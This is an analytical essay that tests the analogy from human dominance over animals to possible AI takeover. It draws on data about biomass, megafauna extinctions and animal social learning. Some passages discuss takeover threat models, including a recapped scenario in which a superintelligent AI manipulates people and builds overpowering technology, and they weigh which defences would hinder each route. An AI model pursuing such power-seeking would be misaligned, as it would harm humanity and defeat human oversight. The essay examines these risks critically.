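# How humans came to dominate other species, and what that shows about technological and social routes to power

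## The argument from human power over animals

One species dominates another when it can decide the other's numbers, range and living conditions, and the other cannot do the same in return. Humans dominate chimpanzees and gorillas in this sense. Researchers in several fields disagree about how humans acquired this power. Proposed explanations include individual reasoning, tools, knowledge handed down from earlier generations, cooperation in large groups, and skill at handling animals.

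Many people who write about the risks of artificial intelligence argue by analogy with human power over animals. They reason that humans came to dominate other animals by being more intelligent, so machines more intelligent than humans could come to dominate humans. This worry goes back at least to Alan Turing, who told an audience in Manchester in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control (Russell 2022, *If We Succeed*).

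### The gorilla problem

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the analogy its best-known form in *Human Compatible* (2019). In a passage that Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* quotes at length, he writes that the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally produced the lineage that led to humans around ten million years ago, and that gorillas now have no future beyond the one humans allow them. His "gorilla problem" is the question of whether humans can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" in a world that includes machines far more intelligent than they are.

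The gorilla is a good example because physical strength cannot explain why humans control it. Information Matters repeats a popular estimate that a silverback can lift 815 kilograms, about three times the 263 kilograms with which Hossein Rezazadeh set a weightlifting record. These figures are rough, but gorillas are clearly stronger than humans.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on humans and chimpanzees

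Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use chimpanzees rather than gorillas as their example. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) argues, in the words of AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), that losing control is "the default outcome of building superhuman AI". In the book's online supplement, they add a claim that the gorilla problem lacks, about what kind of difference separates humans from other apes.

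*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* points out that human and chimpanzee brains look much alike inside. Both have a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus. Humans have some different wiring and a more developed prefrontal cortex, but no special "engineering" module that would explain why they can reach the moon. The main difference in gross anatomy is size, with the human brain three or four times larger. This difference developed gradually, as ancestral brains grew slightly bigger and better at each step. Yet the results differ in kind. Yudkowsky and Soares observe in *Is "human-level intelligence" a meaningful concept?* that chimpanzees do no science at all, rather than a worse version of it.

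From this, Yudkowsky and Soares infer a "threshold effect", which they explain with nuclear fission. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which may split further atoms. If each neutron yields fewer than one new neutron on average, the reaction dies out. If it yields more than one, the reaction grows exponentially, even though the individual collisions work the same way. Over a thousand rounds, a factor of 0.99 leaves about four neutrons out of every hundred thousand, while a factor of 1.01 multiplies the starting number by roughly twenty-one thousand. Yudkowsky and Soares think that gradual growth in brains carried our ancestors over a similar threshold sometime after the human and chimpanzee lines split. They add that if this happened with humans, it can probably happen with AI.

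They admit they do not know what the threshold was. It may have been the ability to communicate, the grasp of abstract concepts that made communication worthwhile, something nobody has thought of, or a mixture in which each part had to be good enough before the whole could work. The threshold claim therefore concerns how abruptly human power appeared and leaves open what produced it. The claim is also not essential to their argument, which requires only that AI systems keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people. A threshold would mainly mean less warning before that happened.

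### The argument in premises

Put in steps, the reasoning that these writers share runs roughly as follows.

1. Humans control the fate of other animals, including animals much stronger than they are.
2. They do so because they are more intelligent than those animals.
3. AI systems may come to exceed humans in the same respect.
4. Therefore AI systems could come to control the fate of humans.

Russell's own version in *If We Succeed* is nearly as short. It says that intelligence gives humans power over the world and over other species, that humans will build systems with superhuman intelligence, and that humans therefore face the problem of keeping power over entities more powerful than themselves. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length on AI risk, reduces the argument to a single premise in an essay on the "second species" argument. The premise is that advanced AI would be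 like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans. Carlsmith concludes "That's scary," but immediately adds that the logic is very far from airtight.

The conclusion is only that machines "could" take control, because the four steps give them no reason to do so, and a being may be able to dominate others without ever trying to. Fuller versions of the argument add a motive. For instance, Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, also argues that advanced AI systems will be autonomous agents with long-term, large-scale goals, and that by default those goals will be misaligned with what people want. The comparison with animals bears only on whether a more intelligent newcomer would be able to take charge, so it supports neither claim.

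The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise that humans dominate other animals *because* they are more intelligent. This is a causal claim. Humans differ from gorillas in many ways besides intelligence: they talk, walk upright, have dexterous hands, raise children over many years and live in societies of millions. The premise implies that if these other traits had stayed the same and humans had been less intelligent, they would have been less dominant or not dominant at all. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, states the premise in this causal form, as the view that the difference in power between humans and chimpanzees is "primarily attributable to differences in intelligence".

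Carlsmith gives the example of chimpanzees, which are far more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. It is therefore false that a more intelligent species always controls a less intelligent one. A defender of the premise needs a narrower rule. The threshold claim of Yudkowsky and Soares is one, since on their account both chimpanzees and mice fall below the threshold.

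The premise also risks being true by definition. In *Human Compatible*, Russell defines people and machines as intelligent to the extent that their actions are likely to achieve their aims. In *If We Succeed*, he defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of the objectives and actions of others. Under these definitions, "humans have power over gorillas because they are more intelligent" comes close to meaning that humans get their way because they are good at getting their way. The phrase "human-level intelligence" carries a similar risk when Yudkowsky and Soares use it to mean whatever quality lets humans build and maintain a technological civilisation. These are reasonable ways to talk about AI, where people care about the outcome, but they cannot explain *how* humans came to dominate other species. Carlsmith uses "intelligence" more narrowly, to mean a loose cluster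 of cognitive abilities such as planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering, and explicitly not the achievement of objectives. On this usage the premise could be wrong, so it is worth investigating.

### Three meanings of "intelligence"

Even the narrower usage covers several things. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell attributes to the technology writer Kevin Kelly an old objection to talk of superhuman AI, that intelligence has many dimensions and so "smarter than humans" means nothing. Russell answers with the chimpanzee again. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits, but this doesn't protect them, because they survive only as long as humans allow it. The reply works against Kelly, since a species can lose out without being worse at everything. It also raises the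 question of which dimensions, or which things outside any individual's mind, gave humans their power over other species.

The most familiar explanation for human dominance is individual intelligence, meaning what one mind can work out without knowledge inherited from others. On this view, humans dominate because an individual human, with a brain about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, reasons better than an individual chimpanzee. The writer Magnus Vinding (2020) grants that there is much truth in this, but argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that the decisive differences are symbolic language and technology that builds on earlier technology.

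That points to a second meaning, in which a person is intelligent partly because of what other people have already found out. Suppose a girl learns to bake bread from her father. She watches him knead, copies him, and listens when he tells her that the dough is too wet. This is social learning, which means acquiring behaviour or knowledge from others by watching them, copying them or being taught. Learning to catch a ball, an example from *Limits to Learning*, is different because it happens by trial and error.

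The recipe has a history too. Somebody discovered that ground grain and water bake into food, and somebody else discovered that dough left standing will rise. Others worked out how to keep a starter alive between batches, mill finer flour and build an oven that holds its heat. Neither the girl nor her father could have worked out alone how to turn wild grass into a loaf, and neither needs to know that yeast gives off gas. Cumulative culture is know-how of this kind, which people learn from one another and improve over generations beyond what any one of them could invent.

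Foresight Institute's *the software of civilization* attributes a very large share of human ability to culture. It argues that people absorb almost everything they know from the culture around them, and that much the same "software" would run on another person's brain. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that in many environments a lone human with no help and no education would do worse than a chimpanzee. A human raised by chimpanzees would have a fully human brain but no human cultural inheritance, so what that person could and could not do would indicate how much each contributes.

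A third meaning of "intelligence" is the capacity of a whole society. No individual knows how to make a rifle from ore, timber and chemicals, or how to run a national park, but organised groups do both. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on evolution and AI, credits human dominance over stronger and faster species to intelligence, "in particular collective intelligence". The technologist Ramez Naam goes further in a 2010 passage quoted in Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines*. He describes groups of people, working together with software and vast stores of recorded knowledge, as greater-than-human intelligences that already exist. Inherited knowledge and collective capacity usually go together, but a hermit with a good library has only inherited knowledge. A large crowd of strangers who share no skills has little of either.

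### Technological and social routes to power

Any kind of advantage in intelligence can turn into control by a technological or a social route. The technological route means gaining control by changing the physical world with tools, weapons and know-how, which does not require persuading anyone. A fence, for example, holds cattle whatever they think of the farmer. The social route means gaining control through other agents, which covers two quite different activities.

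People often use "social intelligence" to refer to two different abilities, though a species might be very good at one and poor at the other. One is cooperation within the group that gains power, including coordination, teaching and trade. Hunters who surround an animal together use this ability, and they need not rely on the animal's own social behaviour. The other is the ability to influence the animals under control through their own social responses. A trainer who uses praise and attention to get a dog to come when called relies on the dog's readiness to respond to a companion.

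Transpolitica lists three ways in which physically weaker humans hold off gorillas, elephants and tigers: technologies such as spears, tranquilliser guns and enclosures; strength of numbers; and "raw cunning". The first belongs to the technological route and the second to cooperation among the dominant. Cunning is harder to classify because it can be either know-how or social skill aimed at the dominated. A hunter who outwits deer by digging a pit on their path is using know-how, since the pit would work just as well on an animal with no social life. Cunning counts as social skill only when it works through the animal's responses to a companion, a leader or a rival.

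### Why the cause matters

Even for someone who accepts all four steps of the argument, which AI systems to worry about depends on what "the same respect" in the third premise means. If it means individual reasoning, the danger would come from a single system that reasons better than any person, and it might arrive before that system had allies, factories or a following. Progress on tests of unaided reasoning would then be the thing to watch.

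The forum post *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that better brains mattered little for our ancestors until culture let learning accumulate across generations. AI systems, as Yudkowsky and Soares remark, have had some knowledge of language, science and industry from the start, so they don't need to spend generations acquiring it. But humans have that knowledge too, so it gives AI systems no lead over them. If inherited knowledge explains human dominance, the question is whether AI systems can add to that knowledge, and pass on what they add, faster than people do.

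If the capacity of whole societies was decisive, numbers and organisation would matter more than the brilliance of any one system. *The software of civilization* draws the reassuring conclusion that a machine that can think as an individual human does will contribute one more human's effort. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* starts from much the same premise but reaches the alarming conclusion that "merely human-level" AI systems could still defeat humanity, by quickly coming to rival human civilisation in total population and resources. The two disagree about how many such machines there will be and how well they will work together, and testing one machine's reasoning would not settle that.

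How an AI might gain power matters as well as what kind of intelligence it has. Cold Takes also recaps an older scenario in which a superintelligent AI manipulates humans and creates overpowering technologies, and these two powers call for different defences. Limiting access to laboratories, weapons and factories would hinder an AI that relied on its own technology, but would do much less against one that persuaded the people who already control them, since it might need very little equipment of its own.

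## How much power humans have over other animals, and since when

An explanation of human dominance has to account for how large that dominance is and when it began. For example, if humans had little power over other species for most of their existence, a trait they had all along cannot explain the change by itself.

### The weight of humans, livestock and wild mammals

Biologists compare the abundance of animals as different in size as whales and mice by their biomass, the combined weight of all living members of a group. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) drew on hundreds of studies to estimate the biomass of all forms of life. It put humans at about 0.06 billion tonnes of carbon, livestock at 0.1 billion and all wild mammals, including whales, at 0.007 billion. People and their livestock therefore outweigh wild mammals by more than twenty to one. According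 to calculations published by the researchers' group, Milo Lab, the figure for wild land mammals is uncertain by a factor of about four. Even if those animals weighed four times the estimate, the ratio would still be about ten to one.

In *The global biomass of wild mammals* (2023), Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues tried to improve on the estimate for wild mammals. They found worldwide head counts for 392 species of land mammal, mostly in the Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature. They used these species to train a statistical model that predicts how densely a species lives from traits such as its body mass, range and place in the food chain, then applied it to another 4,413 species that had no counts. They multiplied density by range and body mass to get each species' total weight. They estimated the live weight of wild land mammals at about 20 million tonnes,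 with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 38 million, and that of marine mammals at about 40 million tonnes (20 to 80 million). Livestock came to about 630 million tonnes, humans to 390 million, and domestic dogs to about as much as all wild land mammals.

The ecologist Luca Santini and colleagues objected to using Red List totals. They multiplied densities measured at particular sites by the size of each species' range, and got a combined weight of 55 million tonnes for just 158 species. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al.*, answered that researchers tend to study animals where they are plentiful, so local densities exaggerate the total. Santini's method implies twenty eastern grey kangaroos for every person in Australia, and ten times the accepted number of blue wildebeest, one of the best-monitored species. The reply is strong for large, well-counted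 animals, which make up most of the disputed weight. Even 55 million tonnes is less than a tenth of the weight of livestock.

In 2025 Greenspoon and colleagues extended the estimates back to 1850. The Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025) reports that the total weight of wild mammals has since fallen by 70%, from about 200 million tonnes to 60 million, while that of humans has risen by roughly 700% and that of domesticated animals by 400%. Nature Asia puts the fall in wild mammals more cautiously at "more than half". Marine mammals account for most of the decline, falling from about 130 million tonnes to 40 million, largely because of industrial hunting in the mid-twentieth century. Subtracting them from the totals leaves a fall on land from about 70 million tonnes to 20 million. The African elephants alive in 1850 weighed about as much as all wild land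 mammals do now.

Estimates for earlier periods are much less certain. Our World in Data gives about 120 million tonnes of land mammals 100,000 years ago, nearly all wild, and 90 million tonnes 10,000 years ago. Combined with the later figures, this would mean that about half of the total loss of wild mammals on land came after 1850. But *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* warns that people who cite such comparisons have largely ignored how uncertain the pre-human baseline is. The 2018 census took its baseline from a 2008 estimate by the palaeontologist Anthony Barnosky, who simply chose the inputs that seemed most reasonable.

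Weight is also an imperfect measure of dominance. In the 2018 census, the total weight of termites is nearly that of humans, yet termites do not control what happens to other animals. The livestock figure is better evidence, because farmers decide how many cattle there are, where they live and when they die. Even the success of some wild species depends on people. The white-tailed deer, which has the greatest total weight of any wild land mammal, has probably benefited from the decline of wolves.

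### Humans as predators

Rates of killing give a more direct measure of one species' power over another. In *The Unique Ecology of Human Predators*, Darimont, Fox and colleagues (2015) collected 2,125 estimates of the share of a prey population that predators kill each year. They found that human hunters and fishers kill adult prey at up to 14 times the median rate of other predators.

That top figure applies to fish. On land, according to the Raincoast Conservation Foundation's *The human super predator revealed*, humans kill adult herbivores such as deer at about the same rate as other predators, but kill large carnivores at nine times the rate. Hakai Magazine's *Humans Kill 14 Times More Adult Fish Than Wild Predators* puts the figure at 4.3 times for medium-sized carnivores. The carnivore figures are the most relevant to dominance, because adult wolves, bears and cougars have few other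 enemies. Humans regularly kill the animals best equipped to kill them, mostly for trophies or to remove competitors rather than for food.

The focus on adults matters because adults do the breeding. On the Canadian islands of Haida Gwaii, the biologist Tom Reimchen found that 22 predator species together took no more than 2% of the adult fish at a freshwater site. Nearby fisheries took half or more of the adult salmon in a run.

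Humans also prey on far more kinds of animal than other predators do. Darimont, Cooke and colleagues found in *Humanity's diverse predatory niche and its ecological consequences* (2023) that people use 14,663 of 46,755 vertebrate species, or 31%. Compared with 19 other predators over the same geographic ranges, humans exploited about 5 to 300 times as many species. They defined predation broadly, to include catching live animals for the pet trade. When they counted only species used for food, the range was about 4 to 122 times.

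Both studies describe modern people with motor vessels, guns and world markets. The 2023 paper cites a survey of contemporary subsistence hunting that found only 504 prey species in about 800,000 records of kills. The two studies' figures therefore cannot show how much power early humans had.

### The loss of the largest animals

The best evidence about early human power comes from extinctions. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024), in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, count 57 species of plant-eating land mammal weighing a tonne or more that lived in the late Quaternary, which in their data covers roughly the last 129,000 years. Only 11 survived to the year 1000. The extinct species include mammoths, giant ground sloths and a giant marsupial. Few small mammals, plants or sea creatures died out over the same period, and no other extinctions in the last 66 million years fell so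 disproportionately on large animals.

The two serious explanations are climate change and the spread of *Homo sapiens*. They are hard to separate by date alone. In North America, for example, people arrived roughly when the last ice age was ending. Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014), in *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, compared places instead. They listed 177 large mammals that disappeared from the world or from a continent between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago, and calculated the proportion of large mammals that each of 229 countries and regions had lost.

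They then tested how well climate and hominin history predicted those losses. For climate, they measured how much temperature and rainfall differed between the coldest part of the last ice age and today, and how fast animals would have had to move to stay in the same conditions. They also sorted regions by their history of hominins (humans and their extinct relatives). Hominins evolved in sub-Saharan Africa. In much of Eurasia, animals had lived alongside earlier hominins such as Neanderthals before *Homo sapiens* came. In Australia and the Americas, *Homo sapiens* was the first hominin to arrive.

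Hominin history accounted for 64% of the variation in large mammal losses between places, compared with 20% for the best climate model. The climate changed by similar amounts in Africa and South America, but no country in sub-Saharan Africa lost more than 13% of its large mammals, while Uruguay lost 78%. California lost 53% despite a fairly stable climate. Temperature change predicted losses only in Eurasia.

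These percentages describe how well each factor predicts the map, so they do not mean that humans caused 64% of the extinctions. The hominin categories also closely follow the continents, so other differences between continents could contribute to the result. Animals that had evolved alongside hominins mostly survived, while animals with no experience of them often died out, which suggests that human power depended partly on the animals' history with hominins. Another possibility is that the most vulnerable African species had already died out.

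The timing of the extinctions is further evidence against climate as the cause. Svenning and colleagues point out that large mammals had survived many earlier ice ages, some of them colder. Relatives of the elephant lived in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million before they vanished. Researchers have also tracked herds by counting the spores of fungi that grow on dung. In Australia the spores declined about 41,000 years ago, when the climate was not changing much, and in parts of North America they declined before the cold spell that some researchers blame for the extinctions. At some sites in Brazil and Peru, however, the decline coincided with a change in climate.

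The question is still disputed. Svenning co-wrote both the 2014 analysis and the 2024 review, so the two are not independent. *Destructive by nature*, a 2025 essay, notes that two recent and sophisticated modelling studies reached opposite conclusions, and that archaeological sites linking people with the extinct animals are rare. Sandom and colleagues, however, cite work suggesting that such sites are no rarer than one should expect. *Warming, thresholds and extinctions*, a 2026 review, attributes part of the disagreement to how few extinctions have been directly dated. *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks* (2026) still calls the South American evidence inconclusive.

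Some of the physical evidence has also weakened. Archaeologists had interpreted a cut on the leg bone of an extinct Australian kangaroo as a mark of butchery. *Australia's First Peoples* (2025) argues that someone probably made the cut after the bone had dried out or fossilised, perhaps while collecting fossils. On Madagascar, where the extinctions are recent, climate and people both seem to have played a part. *Patterns of late Holocene and historical extinctions on Madagascar* (2025) concludes that a drying climate started the decline in the driest region while farmers and herders started it in wetter ones, and that the spread of farming and herding then completed the extinctions everywhere.

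On balance, the worldwide pattern makes a large human role likely, even though the cause of many individual extinctions remains unknown.

### When human power began

David Chapman, a writer and former AI researcher, uses early human history to dispute the argument from chimpanzees. In *Better without AI*, which a reader quotes in the discussion of the forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, he writes that "for hundreds of thousands of years humans were not more powerful than chimpanzees". He adds that strongly empowering technologies began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution rather than any rise in innate intelligence.

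The table lists the main dates. The dates for the extinctions and population declines come from Svenning and colleagues, and the figures for early farming come from *Circling the drain*, a paper on the current extinction crisis.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 300,000 to 200,000 years ago | *Homo sapiens* appears in Africa |
| 76,000 to 32,000 years ago | Most surviving species of large mammal begin a long decline, at different times in different regions |
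| 60,000 to 40,000 years ago | Most of the large animals of Australia and New Guinea die out |
| 20,000 to 15,000 years ago | Extinctions begin in the Americas, where some continue until 7,000 to 5,000 years ago |
| About 11,000 years ago | Farming begins, with about 4 million people alive |
| About 1,000 and 600 years ago | Madagascar and then New Zealand lose their largest animals |
| 1850 to the present | Wild mammals lose more than half their remaining weight, while humans and livestock multiply |

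Chapman is right that humans showed little visible sign of dominance for a long time. If *Homo sapiens* appeared 300,000 years ago and the Australian extinctions began 60,000 years ago, the period before those extinctions covers 80% of the species' history. If the species appeared only 200,000 years ago, that period still covers 70%.

The claim about "a few thousand years" is harder to defend. If humans caused even a large share of the Australian and American extinctions, they were already wiping out animals much larger than themselves tens of thousands of years before farming. Chimpanzees are not known to have done anything similar. Humans also had to cross the sea to reach Australia, while chimpanzees have never spread beyond the forests and woodlands of tropical Africa.

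The quiet period may also have been less quiet than it seems. Svenning and colleagues describe emerging evidence that earlier hominins contributed to losses of large animals in Africa and Eurasia before *Homo sapiens* spread. If so, some power over other species is older than our own species, and the mild extinctions in Africa during the last 129,000 years are weak evidence of what people there could do.

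Exterminating a species falls short of full dominance. Hunters who killed mammoths faster than the mammoths could breed probably did not know the total effect, and they did not choose where the survivors lived. At the start of farming, 4 million people weighing 50 kilograms each would have totalled 0.2 million tonnes, compared with some 90 million tonnes of land mammals. Humans first gained detailed control over the numbers and living conditions of other animals through domestication, and they extended it to the great whales only in the last two centuries. Governments banned commercial hunting of the largest whale species about 40 years ago, and they now decide whether to let whales recover.

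So Chapman's claim fits this kind of control much better than the power to destroy. The record contains no evidence that humans determined the numbers or range of chimpanzees, in particular, before farming. On either measure, human power has grown far too fast since 1850 for a change in innate intelligence to explain it.

### A sample of one

The history of human dominance, however well dated, covers only one species. The forum post objects that comparing humans with chimpanzees gives "a sample size of 1", and looks for other cases in which a smarter animal lives beside a less smart one. Chimpanzees share some of their range with lions and leopards, but they do not control those animals and are quite often killed by them. Similarly, elephants are far more intelligent than gnats but do not control how many gnats there are. The post's author, who admits to being no expert, knows of no general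 pattern in which the smartest animal in an area rules the rest.

These cases, like Carlsmith's example of chimpanzees and mice, are what the threshold proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares would produce. If only one of 100 species had crossed the threshold, only the 99 pairs that include it, out of 4,950, would show dominance. The other 98% would look like chimpanzees and leopards. The post reaches much the same view, that humans differ qualitatively from other animals, but leaves open whether a further divide exists between humans and AI.

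The reply shows that intelligence could still explain human power, but offers no evidence that it does. A threshold in language or accumulated technology would set humans apart in the same way, so comparing leopards with chimpanzees cannot show whether intelligence was the cause.

Extinct hominins come closest to a second case. Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours and lived among the large animals of Eurasia for hundreds of thousands of years, but most of the major losses of those animals came after *Homo sapiens* began to spread. If humans caused those losses, a large brain was not enough on its own to dominate other species. The evidence is weak because there were few Neanderthals and some Eurasian species had already died out in their time.

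A comment under the post also gives a reason to expect no steady advantage for smarter animals: the Hawk–Dove game, which grew out of work by John Maynard Smith and George Price in 1973. Two animals want a resource worth *V*. A "Hawk" fights for it and a "Dove" gives way. A Hawk that meets a Dove takes everything, two Doves get *V*/2 each on average, and two Hawks fight, so each can expect (*V* − *C*)/2, where *C* is the harm the loser suffers from injury. If *C* is greater than *V*, neither strategy takes over. The population settles where a fraction *V*/*C* of the animals are Hawks, because both strategies then do equally well. With *V* = 2 and *C* = 8, a quarter of the animals are Hawks.

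This result doesn't involve intelligence. The model describes rivals of the same species, so it applies only loosely to chimpanzees and leopards, but the risk of injury limits fights between species too. When *C* falls below *V*, fighting is always the better strategy. Another commenter suggests that intelligence became much more useful once an animal could make better weapons than other animals grow. A weapon that kills from a distance lowers its user's risk of injury.

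## Tool use without cumulative improvement in animals and early hominins

The ability to make tools does not seem to explain human power by itself, even if weapons made intelligence more useful. Chimpanzees, monkeys and crows use tools, and none of them dominates other species. Human ancestors were making stone tools about three million years before Australia's large animals died out. These tools helped them get food but hardly improved for very long periods.

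### How chimpanzees, capuchins and crows use tools

A chimpanzee cracks a nut by setting it on a root or flat stone, which serves as an anvil, and hitting it with a stone or wooden hammer. At Bossou, in Guinea, some chimpanzees also wedge a smaller stone under the anvil to steady it (Reindl, Tennie and colleagues, 2022, *Young children spontaneously invent three different types of associative tool use behaviour*).

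Termite fishing takes more preparation. Chimpanzees in the Goualougo Triangle, in the Republic of Congo, punch a hole in the nest with one stick and draw the termites out with a second, thinner one. Paige (2022), in *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions*, counts five steps in making the second tool. The chimpanzee strips off the leaves, clips the stem to length, splits it lengthwise, frays one end by pulling it through its teeth, and bites the fibres apart to form a brush. A sixth step restores a worn brush by drawing it through a closed fist. Young chimpanzees can maintain a brush at two or three years old and make one at about four. They manage the whole routine, with both tools, between the ages of four and ten, though few master it.

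Capuchin monkeys in South America also combine tools. They pound a beehive with a stone, then push a stick into the hole to get the honey. New Caledonian crows tear strips from stiff pandanus leaves and use them to fish grubs out of logs. In experiments, the crows will use a short stick to fetch a longer one that reaches the food.

The crows' leaf tools come in wide, narrow and stepped designs that seem to descend from a single original. This makes them one of the better candidates for a tool that animals have improved over generations. However, *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024) notes that no laboratory experiment has confirmed such improvement.

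Chimpanzees sometimes find a better tool that the rest of their group doesn't adopt. They usually drink from tree holes with a sponge of crumpled leaves. At Ngogo, in Uganda, a six-year-old female used a clump of moss instead, which holds more water and needs less preparation. Bădescu, McKerracher and colleagues (2025), in *Atypical tool and object use in wild immature chimpanzees reveals developmental pathways*, found no sign that anyone copied her. The same invention did spread at Sonso, also in Uganda, where the inventor was the group's alpha male. The Ngogo evidence is thin, since the researchers recorded only 67 bouts of object use by young chimpanzees in 15 months and could have missed a few imitators. Still, the two cases suggest that a useful improvement can die out because of who made it.

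### What it takes to show that a skill must be copied

The psychologist Claudio Tennie and others argue that ape skills are latent solutions, meaning behaviours that an untaught individual can reinvent when given the materials and a reason. They therefore doubt that chimpanzees copy their skills from one another, even though different groups have different habits.

Some researchers argue that apes learn from each other, but not how to perform an action. A young chimpanzee sitting beside its mother may learn that nuts contain food and that useful stones lie under a certain tree, but it works out how to hammer for itself. Researchers call the facts about nuts and stones "know-what" and "know-where", and the hammering technique "know-how". If apes cannot copy know-how, no ape can acquire a skill that it couldn't have invented, and improvements cannot build up beyond that limit.

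A latent-solution test checks whether animals can invent a skill without copying it. Researchers give the raw materials to animals that have never seen the skill. If even one animal produces the behaviour, copying is not necessary for it. In such tests, captive chimpanzees have invented nut cracking, and captive gorillas have invented a technique for eating nettles.

When animals fail to invent a skill, the result is much harder to interpret, because they may have had too little time or interest. Kathelijne Koops and colleagues gave nuts and stones to wild chimpanzees in a community that does not crack nuts. About 20 animals made roughly 100 visits over more than a year, and none cracked a nut. The researchers concluded that chimpanzees must copy this skill from others. Critics replied that the animals may not have wanted the nuts.

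A small sample can also mislead. *Untrained Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes schweinfurthii) Fail to Imitate Novel Actions* (Tennie, Call and Tomasello, 2012) describes an earlier experiment in which a few untaught chimpanzees failed to operate a device called the Pan-Pipe. In a later study, other chimpanzees discovered both known techniques without help.

To establish convincingly that a skill must be copied, researchers must first show that many motivated animals fail over a long period, even with everything they need in front of them. They must then show that animals from the same group succeed after watching a skilled companion, and that these learners picked up the method and were not just drawn to the right object.

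Tennie and colleagues tested whether chimpanzees copy actions that reveal nothing useful about objects. They trained a dominant male to perform arbitrary actions for food while others watched. Only one observer copied a familiar action, and it failed to copy a new one. The result supported the view that chimpanzees do not copy know-how, but the observers may have had little reason to pay attention to arbitrary actions.

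### Chimpanzees that learned a skill they had not invented

In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) carried out the first two parts with 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. They built a box that dispensed peanuts. To get a few, a chimpanzee had to find a wooden ball, carry it to the box, pull out a drawer against a spring, hold the drawer open, put the ball in a hole and let the drawer slide back.

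For three months each group had a working box, with about 75 balls scattered around it. No chimpanzee solved it. The chimpanzees clearly wanted the food, since both groups broke the lid off their box in the first week and ate the peanuts inside. The boxes stayed for another eight months without close monitoring, and the keepers never found a ball in either one.

The researchers then trained one adult female from each group in private, in eight daily sessions of about 20 minutes. Over the next two months they ran 39 two-hour sessions per group with the trained female present. Fourteen of the other 64 chimpanzees learned the skill. Each of the fourteen had watched at least nine successes from within a metre and a half before solving the box. A female named Rachel succeeded after nine observations and went on to solve it 926 times, while Renate watched 406 successes and never solved it.

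To test whether the animals had learned by watching, the researchers compared the order in which animals learned with the record of who had watched whom. Animals that had seen more successes tended to learn sooner. By the most cautious estimate, each success a chimpanzee saw raised its learning rate by 46% of the rate for one that had seen none, so a chimpanzee that had seen ten would learn at least 5.6 times as fast as one that had seen none.

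This is stronger evidence than the nut-cracking study because the same groups failed and then succeeded. But between the two phases, the researchers moved the box to the mesh of the indoor enclosure, where a person supplied the food, and they did not test any group in this new arrangement without a trained female. Thieves also stole most of the video from the first phase, so only 71 clips of the failed attempts survive. Van Leeuwen and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet know whether the learners copied know-how or only something cruder, such as which objects mattered.

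The sample is also too small to rule out rare inventors. If one chimpanzee in 50 could solve the box alone, a random sample of 66 would include no such animal about a quarter of the time. One inventor in 50 might be enough to start a tradition in the wild.

### Bumblebees and the two-step box

Bridges and colleagues ran a similar experiment on bees, which have far smaller brains. Their box held sugar solution under a clear lid. A bee could turn the lid by pushing a red tab, but a blue tab blocked the red one, so the bee had to push the blue tab first. That unrewarded step made the task hard, because bees learn mostly by linking an action to an immediate reward.

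Three bumblebee colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day without a trained bee, two of them for 12 days and one for 24. No bee opened a box, though one pushed the blue tab fully aside but went no further. The failure was not due to a general lack of inventiveness, because in an earlier study, Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues (2023), *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning*, some bees had opened a simpler one-step box on their own, including 13 across two colonies without demonstrators.

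Even training demonstrators was difficult. The bees would not touch the blue tab until the researchers put a reward under it, which they then phased out. Each trained bee foraged beside an untrained one for 30 to 40 sessions, and the researchers then tested the untrained bee alone. Five of the 15 untrained bees learned to open the box, although none had ever received a reward for the first step.

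All five successful observers had watched demonstrators that squeezed past both tabs in a single movement. None of the five observers paired with a bee that made two separate pushes succeeded. With so few bees, a split this uneven would arise by chance about one time in 12. If the difference is real, observers may have learned by walking closely behind the demonstrator, as they often did. A bee that followed a squeezing demonstrator would make the right movements itself, so it could learn the whole sequence without imitation in the usual sense.

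The chimpanzee and bee experiments weaken the claim that only humans can learn from others what they fail to work out alone. The bee result weakens it more, because it suggests that such learning requires neither a large brain nor any understanding of what a demonstrator intends.

Neither experiment shows cumulative culture, though. In both, humans designed the solution and spent days teaching it to the first animal. The skill then spread through the group, but nobody observed the animals improving it. Wild bumblebees in temperate regions have little chance to accumulate improvements, because a colony dies within the year and its young queens have little opportunity to learn from experienced bees. These animals may lack a steady supply of useful inventions, or a way of keeping them, more than they lack the ability to learn from a skilled companion.

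### Open-ended culture

Some animal traditions do improve. Pairs of homing pigeons found more efficient routes when researchers kept replacing one bird with a newcomer, because each newcomer brought small changes and the next one learned the better route. In 1953, a young macaque in Japan named Imo began rinsing sand off sweet potatoes in a stream. Within ten years, macaques were dipping the potatoes in the sea between bites, possibly for the taste.

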